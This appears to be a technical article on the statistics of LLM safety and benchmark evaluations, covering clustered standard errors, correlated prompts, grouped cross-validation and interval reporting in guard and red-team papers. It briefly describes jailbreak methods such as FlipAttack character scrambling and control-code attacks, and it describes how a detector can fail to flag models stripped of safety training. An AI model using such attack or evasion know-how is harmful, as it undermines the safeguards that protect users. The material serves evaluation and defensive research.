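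Random folds can hide the problem. If evaluators shuffle a frozen model's 1,000 scores into five folds, each fold contains variants of about 89 of the 100 templates. The fold means then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and dividing by $\sqrt 5$ gives the misleading standard error of 0.95 points. If evaluators instead keep all variants of a template in the same fold, the standard deviation is about 5 points, and the same division gives 2.2.

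Five fold means are too few for a reliable estimate of the standard error, however, and evaluators don't need folds to get one. They can average the scores within each template, take the standard deviation of the 100 averages (about 22 points here) and divide it by $\sqrt{100}$. Developers who have run repeated grouped k-fold validation can do the same after averaging each prompt's results over the repetitions. As with independent prompts, the estimate leaves out training instability.

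### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows groups of different sizes and needs no separate estimate of $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Big)^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the score of prompt $i$ minus the overall mean. The formula adds up these deviations within each group $c$, then squares each total. If related prompts succeed and fail together, the group totals are large and the standard error rises. If their scores are unrelated, positive and negative deviations partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. To estimate $\rho$, evaluators can multiply the deviations of each pair of prompts in the same group, average these products and divide by the variance of the scores.

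Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public evaluations. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading-comprehension questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

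Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, from which we can calculate $\rho$. For the translations in MGSM, $\rho$ is about 0.28. The passages in DROP and RACE-H have varying numbers of questions, so the same calculation gives only upper limits, about 0.54 and 0.09 respectively.

To compare two models on the same prompts, evaluators apply the formula to the difference between the models' scores on each prompt. If the same templates are hard for both models, subtraction removes some of the difficulty that variants of a template share, so $\rho$ may be smaller for the differences than for either model's scores.

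### How large is ρ?

The highest $\rho$ published in recent work, an average of 0.896, needs correcting. It comes from *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on choosing repairs for industrial equipment. The researchers generated 5,180 of their questions from 118 expert rules, about 44 per rule. They report a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

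Their other results suggest a much lower correlation. If $\rho$ were 0.9, a model with 75% accuracy would get nearly all or nearly none of each rule's questions right, so its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.41 across rules. The reported standard deviation is 0.222, and only 7.3% of rule-model pairs have an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. The intervals that De Silva and colleagues computed from rule averages are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10, a $\rho$ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. They may instead have calculated the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which would be about 0.9 if $\rho$ were 0.2.

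Even a design effect of 10 matters for the leaderboard. Comparing the top two models question by question gave a p-value of 0.15, while comparing their averages for each rule gave 0.51. None of the four closest pairs of leading models differed significantly when compared by rule averages.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing the same number of problems from different numbers of sources. GSM-Symbolic consists of school maths problems, with many versions of each template. Qiu ran a small maths model on these problems and repeatedly drew 100 of them, keeping the mix of difficulty the same:

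| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in all four cases, so an evaluator could not have used it to detect the concentration on a few templates.

The estimated $\rho$ was 0.74. With ten problems per template, this gives a design effect of 7.7, which should multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the increase from 2.7 to 9.2 points is a factor of 3.5. Most of the discrepancy arises because Qiu measured how far the scores scatter around the average for the existing 250 templates, and drawing 100 of them without replacement lowered the 2.7 figure. The ordinary standard error, which assumes an unlimited supply of templates, was about 3.4 points. Multiplying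 it by 2.8 gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. For a claim about new templates, the fair comparison is therefore between about 3.4 and 9.4 points.

The correlation was much lower in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of about 0.04 in the public results of 129 submitted systems, and about 0.01 after adjusting for task difficulty. Even a small correlation can reduce precision noticeably when the groups are large. A score from 40 tasks in two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks, so it was about as precise as a score from 26 random tasks.

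Repeated verdicts by one judge on the same item also form a group. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models ten times per item whether a proposed answer matched the reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repeats cannot raise that number above $1/\rho$, which was below two for every judge on this set. The highest value of this limit across all their tests, including those on a harder set, was 3.13.

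Ignoring this correlation can also bias a result. Zhang and Martinez fitted a common statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from its repeated verdicts, without human labels. The model assumes that the verdicts are independent given the correct label, so it treats a consistent judge as an accurate one. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, instructions and dataset, and none of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value computed from human labels. A version with a parameter for $\rho$ had about 90% coverage on the balanced set.

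| Scores | Prompts or ratings per group | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H, questions on one passage | 3 on average | at most 0.09 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks from one repository | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| MGSM, translations of one question | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic, versions of one template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| DROP, questions on one passage | 16 on average | at most 0.54 | 9.3 |
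| DiagnosticIQ, questions from one rule | 44 | about 0.2 (reported: 0.9) | about 10 (reported: 40) |
| One judge's ratings of one item | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4 |

None of these values comes from harmful prompts, but Fomin's detector provides a rough one. The spread of its recall across the six all-malicious datasets implies a $\rho$ of about 0.2 for prompts from the same dataset. The 23,120 prompts in those six datasets therefore give about as much information about recall on a new dataset as 26 independent prompts would. This estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only six datasets.

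The correlations vary too much for any one value to serve as a default. Shared wording doesn't predict them well, since ten translations of one question had a lower correlation than ten versions of a maths template with different numbers.

### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies these ideas to safety tests, which often produce very small counts. One example comes from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. By Kaur's account, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and on four of them its response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that lead to such a response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

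Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, however, or 1,640 in total. The four cases are prompts, but users receive responses, and according to Kaur the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five of them, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.22%. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so responses to the same prompt do not behave like independent draws. Using 1,640 as the sample size would therefore give too narrow an interval. The interval for prompts could also be too narrow if some of the 328 prompts share a template or an attack.

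Correlation matters even more when an evaluation finds no harmful responses. Suppose a model gives none on 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench. Kaur calculates that this result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But the result is only 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

If the 520 prompts are instead 52 groups of ten with $\rho = 0.5$, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Under these assumptions, an evaluation of a model with a 1% harm rate has a 22% chance of finding no harmful responses, compared with 0.5% for independent prompts. At a harm rate of 0.5%, the chance is 47%. Finding no harmful responses is therefore only about 2 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, compared with 14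 times for independent prompts. The upper 95% limit for the harm rate after such a result rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

Using the effective sample size of 95 in the binomial formula would give an upper limit of 3.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, and the probability of seeing no events depends on more than the variance.

Red-teamers who adapt their attacks create stronger dependence between prompts. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the replies to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different person or random seed.

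Published reports rarely contain enough information to make any of these corrections. In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the latest from May 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine described how the results depended on each other.

### Finding groups from the text

Evaluators cannot compute a clustered standard error without knowing the groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer them from the prompts' wording with a Bayesian model:

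1. Turn each prompt into an embedding.
2. Draw a number of clusters $S$ from a prior distribution, whose mean is about half the number of prompts, and merge the most similar prompts until $S$ clusters remain.
3. Assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. Estimate it from the results, starting from a uniform prior, and average the $S$ rates with equal weight.
4. Repeat this for many values of $S$, and give more weight to those whose clusters explain the results better.

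The method was tested on four attacks from Garak, an automated scanner for weaknesses in language models. Each attack used 36 to 64 prompts, run 25 times each against two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. The method's error in predicting results on held-out prompts was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that ignore the clusters. There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as clusters.

The correction can change a comparison between models. For an attack that tries to make a model print raw terminal control codes, a plain average gave success rates of 31% on Mamba and 21% on Pythia. With clusters from sentence embeddings, the rates were 26% and 24%, which narrowed the gap from 10 percentage points to 2. Part of the change comes from giving every cluster equal weight, however many prompts it contains.

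Surprisingly, the corrected intervals were often narrower. For Mamba, the plain interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%, even though the method found fewer independent units. This happened because the model averages over the clusters in the benchmark and does not account for other clusters the benchmark could have contained, so its interval describes the success rate only on these kinds of prompt. A claim about new kinds of prompt would need a wider interval, for the same reason that 0.67 points became 2.2 in the template example.

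Another objection is that prompts with similar text need not have correlated scores. A request to make a poison and a request to treat poisoning may share most of their words but produce opposite responses from a model. Tasks from one repository in SWE-bench share a codebase, yet their results are barely correlated. Conversely, prompts encoded in two schemes may look different but exploit the same weakness.

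Llewellyn and colleagues partly answer this objection, because step 4 uses the results to choose the number of clusters. If merging prompts mixes easy and hard ones, that value of $S$ gets less weight. But the order in which prompts merge depends only on their text, and the results are not used to move individual prompts between clusters. Counting clusters as independent samples also assumes, in effect, that $\rho$ is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The template example has 100 clusters but 182 effective prompts.

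Their own results give the objection some support. For the control-code attack on Mamba, hand-labelled clusters predicted held-out results slightly worse than either set of automatic clusters. For most of the other attacks, the hand labels did as well or better. They also report some clustering in the text of all 15 benchmarks or subsets they examined, including three parts of HarmBench, but this test does not use scores, so it cannot measure how large $\rho$ is. It is safer to use embeddings to propose groups and then estimate $\rho$ from the scores within them.

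### Which groups to count

A high $\rho$ does not always mean that the ordinary standard error is too small. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of maths problems, treating each of its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty as a source and estimating $\rho$ at 0.40. The design effect predicted the extra spread fairly well when every sample contained only 12 of the combinations. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary interval covered the target 99% of the time.

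Harm categories often have this role in a safety benchmark. If every edition has 100 prompts from each of the same ten categories, and the target is the average over those ten, differences between categories add no error. Evaluators should then compute $\rho$ for templates or attacks within the categories. If they want to make a claim about categories that the benchmark leaves out, the ten categories become the groups, so the sample has only ten groups.

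### Unequal groups and too few groups

With unequal groups, large ones count for more than the average size suggests. If group $c$ has $m_c$ prompts, the design effect becomes

$$1 + \left(\frac{\sum_c m_c^2}{n} - 1\right)\rho.$$

Suppose one attack family supplies 300 of the 1,000 prompts and the other 700 come in groups of ten. The average group has 14 prompts, but $\sum_c m_c^2/n$ is 97. At $\rho = 0.5$ the design effect is 49, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error is 6.6 points. Giving every group equal weight would reduce the standard error to 2.6 points, but the score would then estimate the average over groups rather than over prompts.

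The clustered standard error becomes unreliable when there are few groups or when one group dominates. It depends on how much the groups differ, which is hard to estimate from only a few groups. With a single group, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

Qiu tested a closely related method, which resamples whole groups from the evaluation data. On GSM-Symbolic, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. Using the t distribution with $G - 1$ degrees of freedom helps a little, because it raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26 for ten groups and 2.78 for five.

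When there are very few groups, it is better to take $\rho$ from other data. Qiu multiplied the ordinary interval's width by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, with $\rho$ from a pilot study or other systems' results. Coverage on the concentrated samples was then between 93% and 98%, even when all the tasks came from a single repository.

This correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Attack success rates sometimes use the same best-of-several rule, so evaluators should be wary of correcting them this way.

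### Planning by the number of sources

Extra variants add little information when $\rho$ is high, so evaluators should plan the number of sources first. For example, a standard error of one percentage point at 90% accuracy, with $\rho = 0.5$, requires 495 templates and 4,950 prompts if each template has ten variants. With two variants per template, it requires 675 templates and 1,350 prompts. With one prompt per template, it requires 900 templates and 900 prompts.

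Which plan is cheapest depends on the costs. If a new template costs $c_1$ and each prompt made from it costs $c_2$ to write, run and judge, the best number of variants is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If a template costs nine times as much as a variant, this gives three variants per template at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 15 at $\rho = 0.04$.

Comparisons between models need the same adjustment. In Miller's planning example, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 independent questions, or 727 with the variance its assumptions imply. If the questions come in groups of ten and the score differences have a $\rho$ of 0.5, these figures rise to about 5,330 questions from 533 sources and 4,000 questions from 400 sources, respectively.

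Some teams repeatedly test new versions of a model on small samples from one fixed benchmark, and want to know the score on the whole benchmark. For them the plain design effect can mislead. If they draw $G$ of $T$ available groups, and $m$ of the $N$ prompts in each, the variance is approximately

$$\Big(1 - \frac{G}{T}\Big)\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{G} + \Big(1 - \frac{m}{N}\Big)\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{Gm}.$$

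The first term is zero when the sample includes every group. With such corrections, Qiu's predictions of how much the standard deviation would grow were typically within a few per cent of the measured values, except for tasks from a single repository. Without them, the errors were 13% to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25% to 35% on SWE-bench. Evaluators should leave the corrections out when making claims about new attacks, which don't come from a fixed pool.

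A team needs a value of $\rho$ to plan an evaluation, and Qiu recommends estimating it from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 source questions. With 15 to 24 source questions, predictions for GSM-Symbolic were mostly between 12% too low and 16% too high, but with six they could be 38% too low. The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems, so it is worthwhile only if the team reuses the result.

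Evaluators can use earlier results on the same benchmark to estimate $\rho$ before running a new model. On SWE-bench, the results of three other systems were nearly as useful for planning as those of ten. But $\rho$ ranged from about 0.01 to 0.07 across the submitted systems, and a model with different weaknesses may have a different $\rho$ on the same prompts. Evaluators should therefore estimate $\rho$ again from the new model's own scores, if these come from enough sources.

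## How would a report of the score change?

Some safety papers from 2026 print an interval beside each score, and others print only the score. An interval helps only if readers know which sources of error it includes, because two intervals of the same width can mean different things.

### What published intervals cover

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that screens requests to a language model by looking up descriptions of earlier attacks. For each of six jailbreak methods, they tested the guard on 320 harmful and 320 harmless prompts, and on 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks for AI agents. They calculated a Wilson interval for every error rate from one pass over this fixed test set. They report the standard deviation across three random seeds separately, because the three runs used the same prompts and are not independent samples.

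The guard let through none of the 320 prompts disguised with FlipAttack, a method that scrambles a request's characters. The paper gives an upper limit of 1.2% for this rate and warns readers not to take the printed 0.0 as a guarantee. It also advises treating two guards as indistinguishable on an attack if they differ by less than 5.4 points, or 7.3 points on the agent tasks, which are the half-widths of the intervals near 50%. For two guards with rates near 50%, the 5.4-point margin is about right if their results on the same prompts correlate at 0.5, but it should be about 7.7 points if the results are uncorrelated. Either way, the new guard's narrowest lead, 87.4 against 86.5 on a combined score for one attack, is too small to distinguish the two guards.

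The intervals do not include the effect of the guard's training data. When Choi and colleagues withheld FlipAttack from that data, the guard at first let through 15.0% of the FlipAttack prompts. The guard also had fewer training examples in that test, which may explain part of the increase. Still, the upper limit of 1.2% applies only to an attack that was in the training data. The fine-tuned guards that Choi and colleagues trained for comparison also depended heavily on their training data. Versions of one model trained on different attacks refused between 3.2% and 38.3% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test set.

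In one place Choi and colleagues do pool the seeds. Their guard refused 9.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts with its memory (interval 7.2–11.3%) and 16.0% without it (13.6–18.8%). These widths correspond to about 750 decisions, or 250 prompts judged three times. If the seeds nearly always agreed, the intervals should be wider, about 6–13% and 12–21%, and would overlap slightly. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might still show a clear difference. On a second test set the refusal rate fell from 56.9% to 33.5%, which is too large a drop for the pooling to change the conclusion.

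In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) optimised the safety instruction of a small model, Gemma 3 1B, so that the model would refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. They used another language model to expand 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to 300, then divided them into three splits of 100 pairs for optimising, selecting and testing. With the original instruction, attacks succeeded 14–15% of the time on every split, and the model refused 18–19% of harmless requests. The team had assigned the pairs so that difficulty would be equal across splits, so these similar rates do not show that the choice of split matters little. On random splits, the two rates would have had standard errors of about 3.5 and 3.9 points.

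On the test split, they sampled five responses to each request and computed the interval from the spread of the five results. One optimised instruction lowered attack success by 3.86 points, with an interval from 0.99 to 6.73. This interval covers randomness in the model's answers and in the judge, but not the choice of the 100 requests. If the improvement came from about four requests on which attacks always succeeded before and never did afterwards, the standard error from sampling requests would be 1.9 points, compared with the 1.0 that their interval implies. An interval based on the larger standard error would barely exclude zero.

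Their separate selection split was useful. Two of their optimisation methods each produced 11 candidates that improved both rates on the selection split, and 10 of the 11 also improved both on the test split. A third method produced 65 such candidates, but only 31 of them improved both rates on the test split.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, ask how much data a pass/fail decision needs. They study systems that act only when a classifier is confident enough. They certify a group of cases if the upper limit of an exact binomial interval for its error rate is at most 10%, using one part of the data to plan the groups and an independent part to certify them. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 test cases for an 80% chance of passing. Fifty groups certified together need 450 each, or 13,407 each if their true error rate is 9%.

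The certificate covers uncertainty from sampling test cases for a fixed classifier, but not from retraining it. It also assumes that the cases are independent. In the template example with $\rho = 0.5$, matching 179 independent prompts takes roughly 985, so certifying a single group would use almost the whole dataset.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results as F1 scores to two decimal places, without intervals. On a benchmark of agent behaviour, its small guard scored 66.40 and GPT-5.2 scored 66.52. Leaving one type of example out of the guard's training data changed its score to 66.23. Readers can't tell from these figures alone whether the differences are more than noise.

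### One result in four versions

Return to the 1,000 prompts from 100 templates and a classifier that gets the same 900 right whatever it trains on. Let $\rho$ be 0.5 for variants of one template. The developers could report its accuracy in any of these ways:

| Result line | Standard error | Lead of a rival at 92%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90.0% (95% interval 85.8–94.2), one random split, 200 test prompts | 2.1 points | 0.7 |
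| 90.0% (89.5–90.5), five-fold validation repeated ten times, spread of 50 fold scores divided by $\sqrt{50}$ | 0.27 points | 5.5 |
| 90.0% (88.1–91.9), the same 50 scores with the Nadeau–Bengio correction | 0.99 points | 1.5 |
| 90.0% on new templates (85.6–94.4), folds grouped by template, ten repetitions, error from 100 template averages | 2.2 points | 0.7 |

The last column assumes that the rival's developers used the same method, and that a reader has only the two printed lines and treats them as independent. A lead of 1.96 standard errors would be significant at the usual 5% level.

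With the single hold-out, the reader would conclude that the test can't separate the two classifiers. With the naive error, the reader would have almost no doubt that the rival is better. With the corrected error, the rival's lead looks suggestive but unproven. With grouped folds, the lead is again well within the noise, and the reader also learns that more templates would help.

The single hold-out and the grouped folds give almost the same interval, but only the grouped interval has the right width. The hold-out interval doesn't account for the templates. The true standard error of the hold-out estimate for accuracy on new templates is about 2.9 points, so its interval would cover that accuracy only about 85% of the time.

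If both teams used the same prompts, they could compare the classifiers template by template. With a correlation of 0.5 between the classifiers' template averages, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points, and a two-point lead would still not be statistically significant. The correlation would have to be about 0.9 for that lead to be significant. With a correlation of 0.5, the teams would need about 890 templates with ten variants each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference.

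All four lines show 90% because this classifier is no more accurate on templates in its training data than on new ones. If it were, the first three lines would overstate its accuracy on new templates, and another classifier's two-point lead under random folds might come only from memorising templates.

### What to state

A full report of the result would contain the following:

| Item | Entry in the example |
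|---|---|
| Target quantity | Average accuracy on new templates of classifiers trained on 80 templates |
| Unit held out | A template with all its variants |
| Number of groups | 100 templates of 10 prompts, 50 harmful and 50 harmless |
| $k$ and $R$ | 5 folds, 10 repetitions |
| Where tuning took place | Layer and threshold chosen within the training folds |
| Score at the operating threshold | 82% of harmful prompts flagged, 2% of harmless prompts flagged |
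| Interval method | Standard deviation of the 100 template averages, divided by $\sqrt{100}$ |
| Individual scores | All 50 fold scores, and every prompt's results with its template number |

For a frozen model, the number of answers per prompt and the choice of judge replace the entries on folds and training.

The rates at the operating threshold need their own intervals. In the example, 2% of the harmless prompts is ten false alarms, and all ten could be variants of one template. Developers should also say which data they used to set the threshold, since it may work differently on other data. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of their development cases and leave the rest for review. On three outside benchmarks, the full version of the guard decided 73% to 78% of the cases, while a version trained without their calibration method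 decided only 34% to 42%.

With the 50 fold scores, a reader can compute the corrected standard error and spot a training run that failed. Results for individual prompts are more useful, because a reader can use them to compute clustered standard errors and make paired comparisons with later classifiers. Developers who don't want to publish harmful prompts can release the results with anonymous ID numbers in place of the prompts and templates.

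### When the interval crosses the pass mark

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether somebody has removed the safety training from an open model. The tool runs 16 pairs of prompts through the model, such as a request to build a bomb and one to build a birdhouse, and measures how far apart the activations for the two kinds of prompt are, in standard deviations. A model passes if the distance is above 3.5, and the tool reports that it found no safety training if the distance is below 2.0.

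Messenger measured three concepts in each of 14 models and resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times to get an interval for each of the 42 values. The median interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, more than twice the distance between the two thresholds. The pass mark fell within 26 of the intervals and the lower threshold within 14. For most of these measurements, a different set of 16 pairs could plausibly have changed whether the model passed.

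Eight models passed on the concept of harmful content when judged by their single scores. Two of them were modified models that complied with 97% and 100% of harmful test requests. Messenger recommends reporting the lower limit of the interval. If that limit had to exceed 3.5, both modified models would fail, but so would four of the six unmodified ones.

A tester could also report "undecided" when an interval contains the pass mark. On harmful content, two models would then pass, four would fail and eight would be undecided. The tester could add prompt pairs for those eight, but more pairs would probably not identify the two modified models. One kept a separation above 4 at every layer that Messenger examined, and the other closely followed its unmodified parent. Their behaviour had changed in ways that this score does not measure, so a narrower interval would only make a pass more certain.

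The intervals are rough. One model's score, 8.37, lies above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to an upward bias, because the tool picks the direction that best separates the available pairs. But that bias does not explain why two other models score below their intervals. This may happen because resampling leaves only about 10 distinct pairs out of 16, and fewer pairs are easier to separate. If so, the lower limits are too high, which makes them less conservative than they appear.

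The pass mark is uncertain too, because Messenger derived it from the same 14 models. Recomputing it with each model left out in turn gave values between 2.97 and 4.55, and these thresholds classified 10 of the 14 held-out models (71%) in line with their labels. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 45% to 88%. This interval is probably too narrow, since several of the models are versions of the same Llama model.

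Suppose the classifier in the 1,000-prompt example passes if its lower limit is above 88%. It would pass under repeated random folds, even with the corrected error, but fail under the single hold-out or grouped folds. Developers should therefore choose both the method and the pass mark before they see the scores.

### Cost, comparability and the final test

Ten rounds of five-fold validation require 50 fits, which is often too many for a fine-tuned language model but takes little compute for a probe on stored activations. Messenger's 1,000 resamples also used stored activations and needed no further runs of the language models.

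Teams with larger classifiers often train many versions anyway. Pham and colleagues trained fifteen variants of their guard to measure each component's contribution. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter guard 18 times, leaving out one of six attacks at a time and using three seeds for each, though they trained only a small number of added weights. In either case, training one design five times on different parts of the training data would have been a modest addition. For the fifteen variants, it would also have helped show whether a 0.2-point difference in F1 is more than noise.

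A better argument for a single split is that it can make different teams' scores comparable. If every team draws its own folds, the teams' scores differ partly because of the folds. A fixed public split, like the one published with PIDS-Bench, avoids this. Dataset owners can also fix the folds for repeated k-fold validation by adding ten columns to the dataset, one per partition, that give each prompt's fold and always keep related prompts in the same fold.

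A score on a fixed split still depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the test set, and the best of many submissions will benefit from that luck. Suppose 20 teams test equally good classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 200 independent prompts. If their results correlate at 0.5, the top score will be about 92.8% on average. A two-point lead on a public leaderboard could easily arise by chance.

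Repeated k-fold validation never tests the classifier that developers release, so they should set some groups aside before any training or tuning and use them only once, to test the finished model with its final threshold. If they change the model because of the result, they need new data for another final test.

With few groups, such a test can detect only large problems. If the developers reserve 20 of the 100 templates, the final score has a standard error of about 5 points at $\rho = 0.5$. The difference between that score and the k-fold score on the other 80 templates would have to be about 11 points to be significant. The test can therefore catch a wrong threshold or serious leakage, but a release decision that depends on a few points needs more templates.

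### A rule for choosing

If nobody fits anything to the evaluation data, evaluators should test the frozen model on every prompt and compute the error from the groups. Developers who train a classifier need only one grouped hold-out if they can spare several hundred groups for testing. With fewer groups, they should use grouped five-fold validation. They should run it once for a fine-tuned language model and about ten times for a probe, stopping early if two repetitions agree on nearly every prompt. They should also keep a few groups for a final test of the model they release. To support a claim about new attack families or sources, they should hold out whole families or sources and report every score.
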